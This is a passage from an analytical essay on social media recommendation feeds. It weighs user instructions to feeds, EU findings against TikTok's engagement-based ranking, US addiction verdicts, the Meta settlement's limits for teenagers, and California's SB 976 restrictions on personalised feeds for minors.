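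The company still decides how much a user's request counts. Suppose a user asks for less gossip and more woodworking. A gossip clip scores 60 for predicted engagement and a woodworking clip scores 45. If the request lowers the first score and raises the second by 5 points each, the gossip clip still ranks higher, by 55 to 50. The woodworking clip ranks higher only if the adjustment is larger, such as 10 points each. A user who still saw gossip could not tell whether the model had misinterpreted her request or the company had given it too little weight.

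Written instructions can express things that behaviour can't. A viewer can say that she is tired of cooking videos this week but still likes them, which distinguishes satiation from a change of taste. She can also ask to be introduced gradually to opera. Of the four remedies, only written instructions give the system direct information about what Ashton and Franklin call meta-preferences.

Whether an instruction to a feed prevents regret depends largely on when it takes effect. Someone who bans gossip on Sunday afternoon can lift the ban at midnight on Tuesday, when the impulse is strongest. Allcott and colleagues dealt with the same problem by making changes to time limits take effect the next day, and a feed could delay changes to its instructions in the same way.

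The evidence that such features help is indirect, since the music-player experiment showed only that people try to steer. Many people never change a setting, and instructions can go out of date. The people who use an app most compulsively may be the least likely to describe a better feed, so the default objective will matter most for them.

### The European Union and TikTok

Regulators have also begun to demand changes to objectives. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law against those platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do either. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender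 as addictive features. In the Commission's view, constantly "rewarding" people with new content puts them into "autopilot mode". It found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and wants the company to add effective breaks, adapt the recommender and disable infinite scroll over time.

The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These signs are more informative than total viewing time, but they don't prove compulsion, since a teenager who opens TikTok thirty times a day may be answering messages from friends. A regulator could learn more by asking TikTok to compare people's use with limits they set for themselves.

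Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July and a third set in November, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. The November findings, the most relevant to ranking, concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more of them. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations,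 according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The officials also said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly.

Companies normally have their own reason to avoid repetition, because people get bored of it, but the Commission is concerned about content that people keep watching even though it makes them feel worse. TikTok's practice of not showing two videos in a row with the same sound or creator would not prevent this, since many different people can post videos about feeling hopeless.

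*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when ranking videos, give more weight to users' explicit preferences and make its controls more accessible. The Commission judged existing measures, such as the "not interested" button, ineffective.

This would probably reduce regret, because the system would no longer count an hour of impulsive watching as a success. But viewing time also helps a feed detect when people are bored, since a skip after two seconds is often the first sign that someone has had enough. If TikTok replaced viewing time with likes and comments, publishers could turn to divisive posts to attract comments, as they did on Facebook. The result would depend on how many people state their preferences and which signals TikTok uses for everyone else.

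TikTok rejected the November findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate". All three sets of findings were still preliminary that month, and the company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

### American verdicts and settlements

In March 2026, the jury in the Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg testified held Meta and YouTube responsible for damage to a young woman's mental health. She said she had been addicted to their apps since childhood. The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

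In a larger case, 29 states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had misled the public about the risks. In the second week, before any verdict, Meta settled with 51 states and territories, including many that were not part of the trial. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The federal judge soon approved the deal with the 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

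Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes, so the settlement is not evidence that the states were right about addiction. Its terms are more informative about what American officials think would help. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main changes for users under 18:

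- A default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. It falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.
- A default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would extend to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on the same condition.
- No display of the number of likes or reactions.
- The option of a feed that is not personalised.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) reports that Meta must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes of total use, with increasingly long and prominent pauses. Prompts will give them the option to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed.

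In the two-selves model, the value of a pause depends on how long impulse would otherwise keep someone watching. If clips last 15 seconds, a pause after 15 minutes comes after 60 clips. Suppose a viewer loses interest at the start, but each clip has a 90% chance of tempting her to watch the next. She will almost certainly have left before the pause. If the chance is 99%, there is a 55% chance that she will still be watching, and the pause could save her a good deal of time she would regret.

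A student who keeps to a personal time limit may miss what her friends are saying at night, but she misses much less if the night block closes Instagram for all of them at once. This fits what Bursztyn and colleagues found about students leaving a platform together. A block on one company's apps is weaker because the conversation can move to TikTok or Snapchat, which may be why the limits tighten if rivals agree to them.

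Neither the limits nor the pauses change how Meta ranks posts. A teenager who keeps the personalised feed could be as bored during the two hours as she was before. Two hours a day is 730 hours a year, which is plenty of time for a feed to influence her tastes.

The American cases rest on a distinction between a platform's design and its content. Section 230, a federal law, partly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that the law does not automatically shield platforms from claims about how they design their products. But a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

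### California's law and the feed as a mirror

California has gone further than the settlement by restricting personalisation itself. Its law SB 976 bars companies from giving users they know are minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. A feed counts as addictive if it selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. From January 2027, companies must also follow state rules on assessing users' ages.

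| | Meta settlement | SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Facebook and Instagram | Any service with an "addictive feed" as a significant part |
| Personalised feed for minors | Available, with an option to turn it off | Not allowed without a parent's consent |
| Default daily limit | Two hours on the apps | One hour on the personalised feed |

Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, argued that the restrictions on personalised feeds violate the right to free speech. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge, Edward Davila, declined to block the restrictions. In 2024 the US Supreme Court had recognised that a platform can express itself by deciding which posts to exclude or demote, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that only respond to users' behaviour. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an appeals court opinion (Nelson, 2025) described a spectrum from feeds that convey a platform's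 own message to feeds that reflect the preferences users reveal through their behaviour.

Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, placed the three companies' feeds at the second end, concluding that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" showing users the interests they already appear to have. The companies said that their message was roughly "we think you will find this interesting", but Davila replied that they leave it to an algorithm to determine what "this" is. A ban on hate speech expresses a moral judgement, but a feed full of cat videos doesn't mean that the company has decided cats are good.

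This reasoning is in tension with the claim that feeds shape those interests. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California itself told the appeals court in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". The two positions are legally compatible because a feed can create a habit without expressing the company's views, and Davila was deciding only whether it expresses them.

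The mirror is a misleading description of how feeds work, though. A feed can turn a viewer's slight preference into a strong one, and what she sees also depends on the weights the company has chosen. Davila considered the point that employees choose the objective, and held that a decision to maximise engagement is not in itself an expressive message. That decision still affects which of the viewer's interests the feed reflects, even if the holding may be right as law.

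If higher courts adopt this reasoning, it could affect which remedies companies prefer. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers also reflects its users, so a state could presumably regulate it as easily as one ranked by watch time. A company that promoted science videos because it thought they were good for teenagers would be making its own value judgement, and might have a stronger claim to protection.

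SB 976 also leaves some room for feeds that users steer. It exempts posts that a user has "expressly and unambiguously" requested, and requests to block or prioritise particular posts. A teenager can therefore follow a woodworker and see their videos. It is less clear whether a general instruction such as "more woodworking" would qualify.

For a teenager without a parent's consent, the law would largely end the feedback loop between her behaviour and her feed, which is the most direct way for a company to change her individual tastes. Popular posts could still influence what everyone likes. Her feed would probably bore her more, since it could not reflect her interests or what she had just watched. She might also use it less, as adults did when Facebook and Instagram gave them chronological feeds, and so spend less time that she later regrets.

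Critics of the law object that it restricts teenagers' rights. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed with two other organisations. The three groups argue that young people have a right to receive what other users post, including through recommendations. For example, a boy with a rare illness might never think to search for the person whose videos would help him most. Critics raised a similar objection to the Meta settlement, because the states obtained concessions that might not have survived a constitutional challenge if a legislature or court had imposed them.

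Davila also refused to block the feed restrictions while the companies appealed, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The appeal was still pending in October. California has meanwhile passed another law, which bars social media companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, as Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports.

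### What "addictive" means in law

SB 976 defines an addictive feed by whether it is personalised, not by how people use it. The term therefore covers a personalised feed that a child uses for five minutes a week, but not a chronological feed that a child cannot stop scrolling through. The companies prefer the term "personalized". Legislators may have good reason to use a definition that a company can apply without diagnosing anyone, but the label is not evidence that the feeds addict people.

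"Addiction" is defined in different ways. The economic definition used by Allcott and colleagues can fit someone who merely wishes she scrolled for twenty minutes less. The European Commission refers to compulsive behaviour and reduced self-control. A doctor would normally also look for serious harm to the patient's life. Evidence of addiction in the economists' sense is fairly strong, but it does not establish addiction as most people understand it.

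California's legislature relied partly on a finding that more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds report using social media "constantly", and on a US Surgeon General's report that raised concerns about poor sleep, depression and self-harm. Heavy use and depression can go together without the use causing the depression. Unhappiness may lead a teenager to scroll more, or trouble at home or school could cause both. Mike Masnick makes a related complaint in a Techdirt post about the trade group NetChoice. He argues that the judges who upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors in June 2026 recited horror stories and ignored substantial evidence that the picture is more complicated.

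The experiments partly support the sceptics, since giving up or cutting down on social media improved well-being only slightly on average. But most participants were adults, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. The Los Angeles jury had to decide what happened to one young woman, which cannot be inferred from a small average effect, and her case does not show how common such harm is.

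The Meta settlement could produce better evidence about teenagers. It gives an independent auditor extensive access to Meta's information and requires the company to interrupt young users at set times. If the auditor could see how many leave at each interruption, and Meta asked a random sample whether they had meant to stay so long, the results would help distinguish teenagers who scroll on impulse from those who are enjoying themselves.
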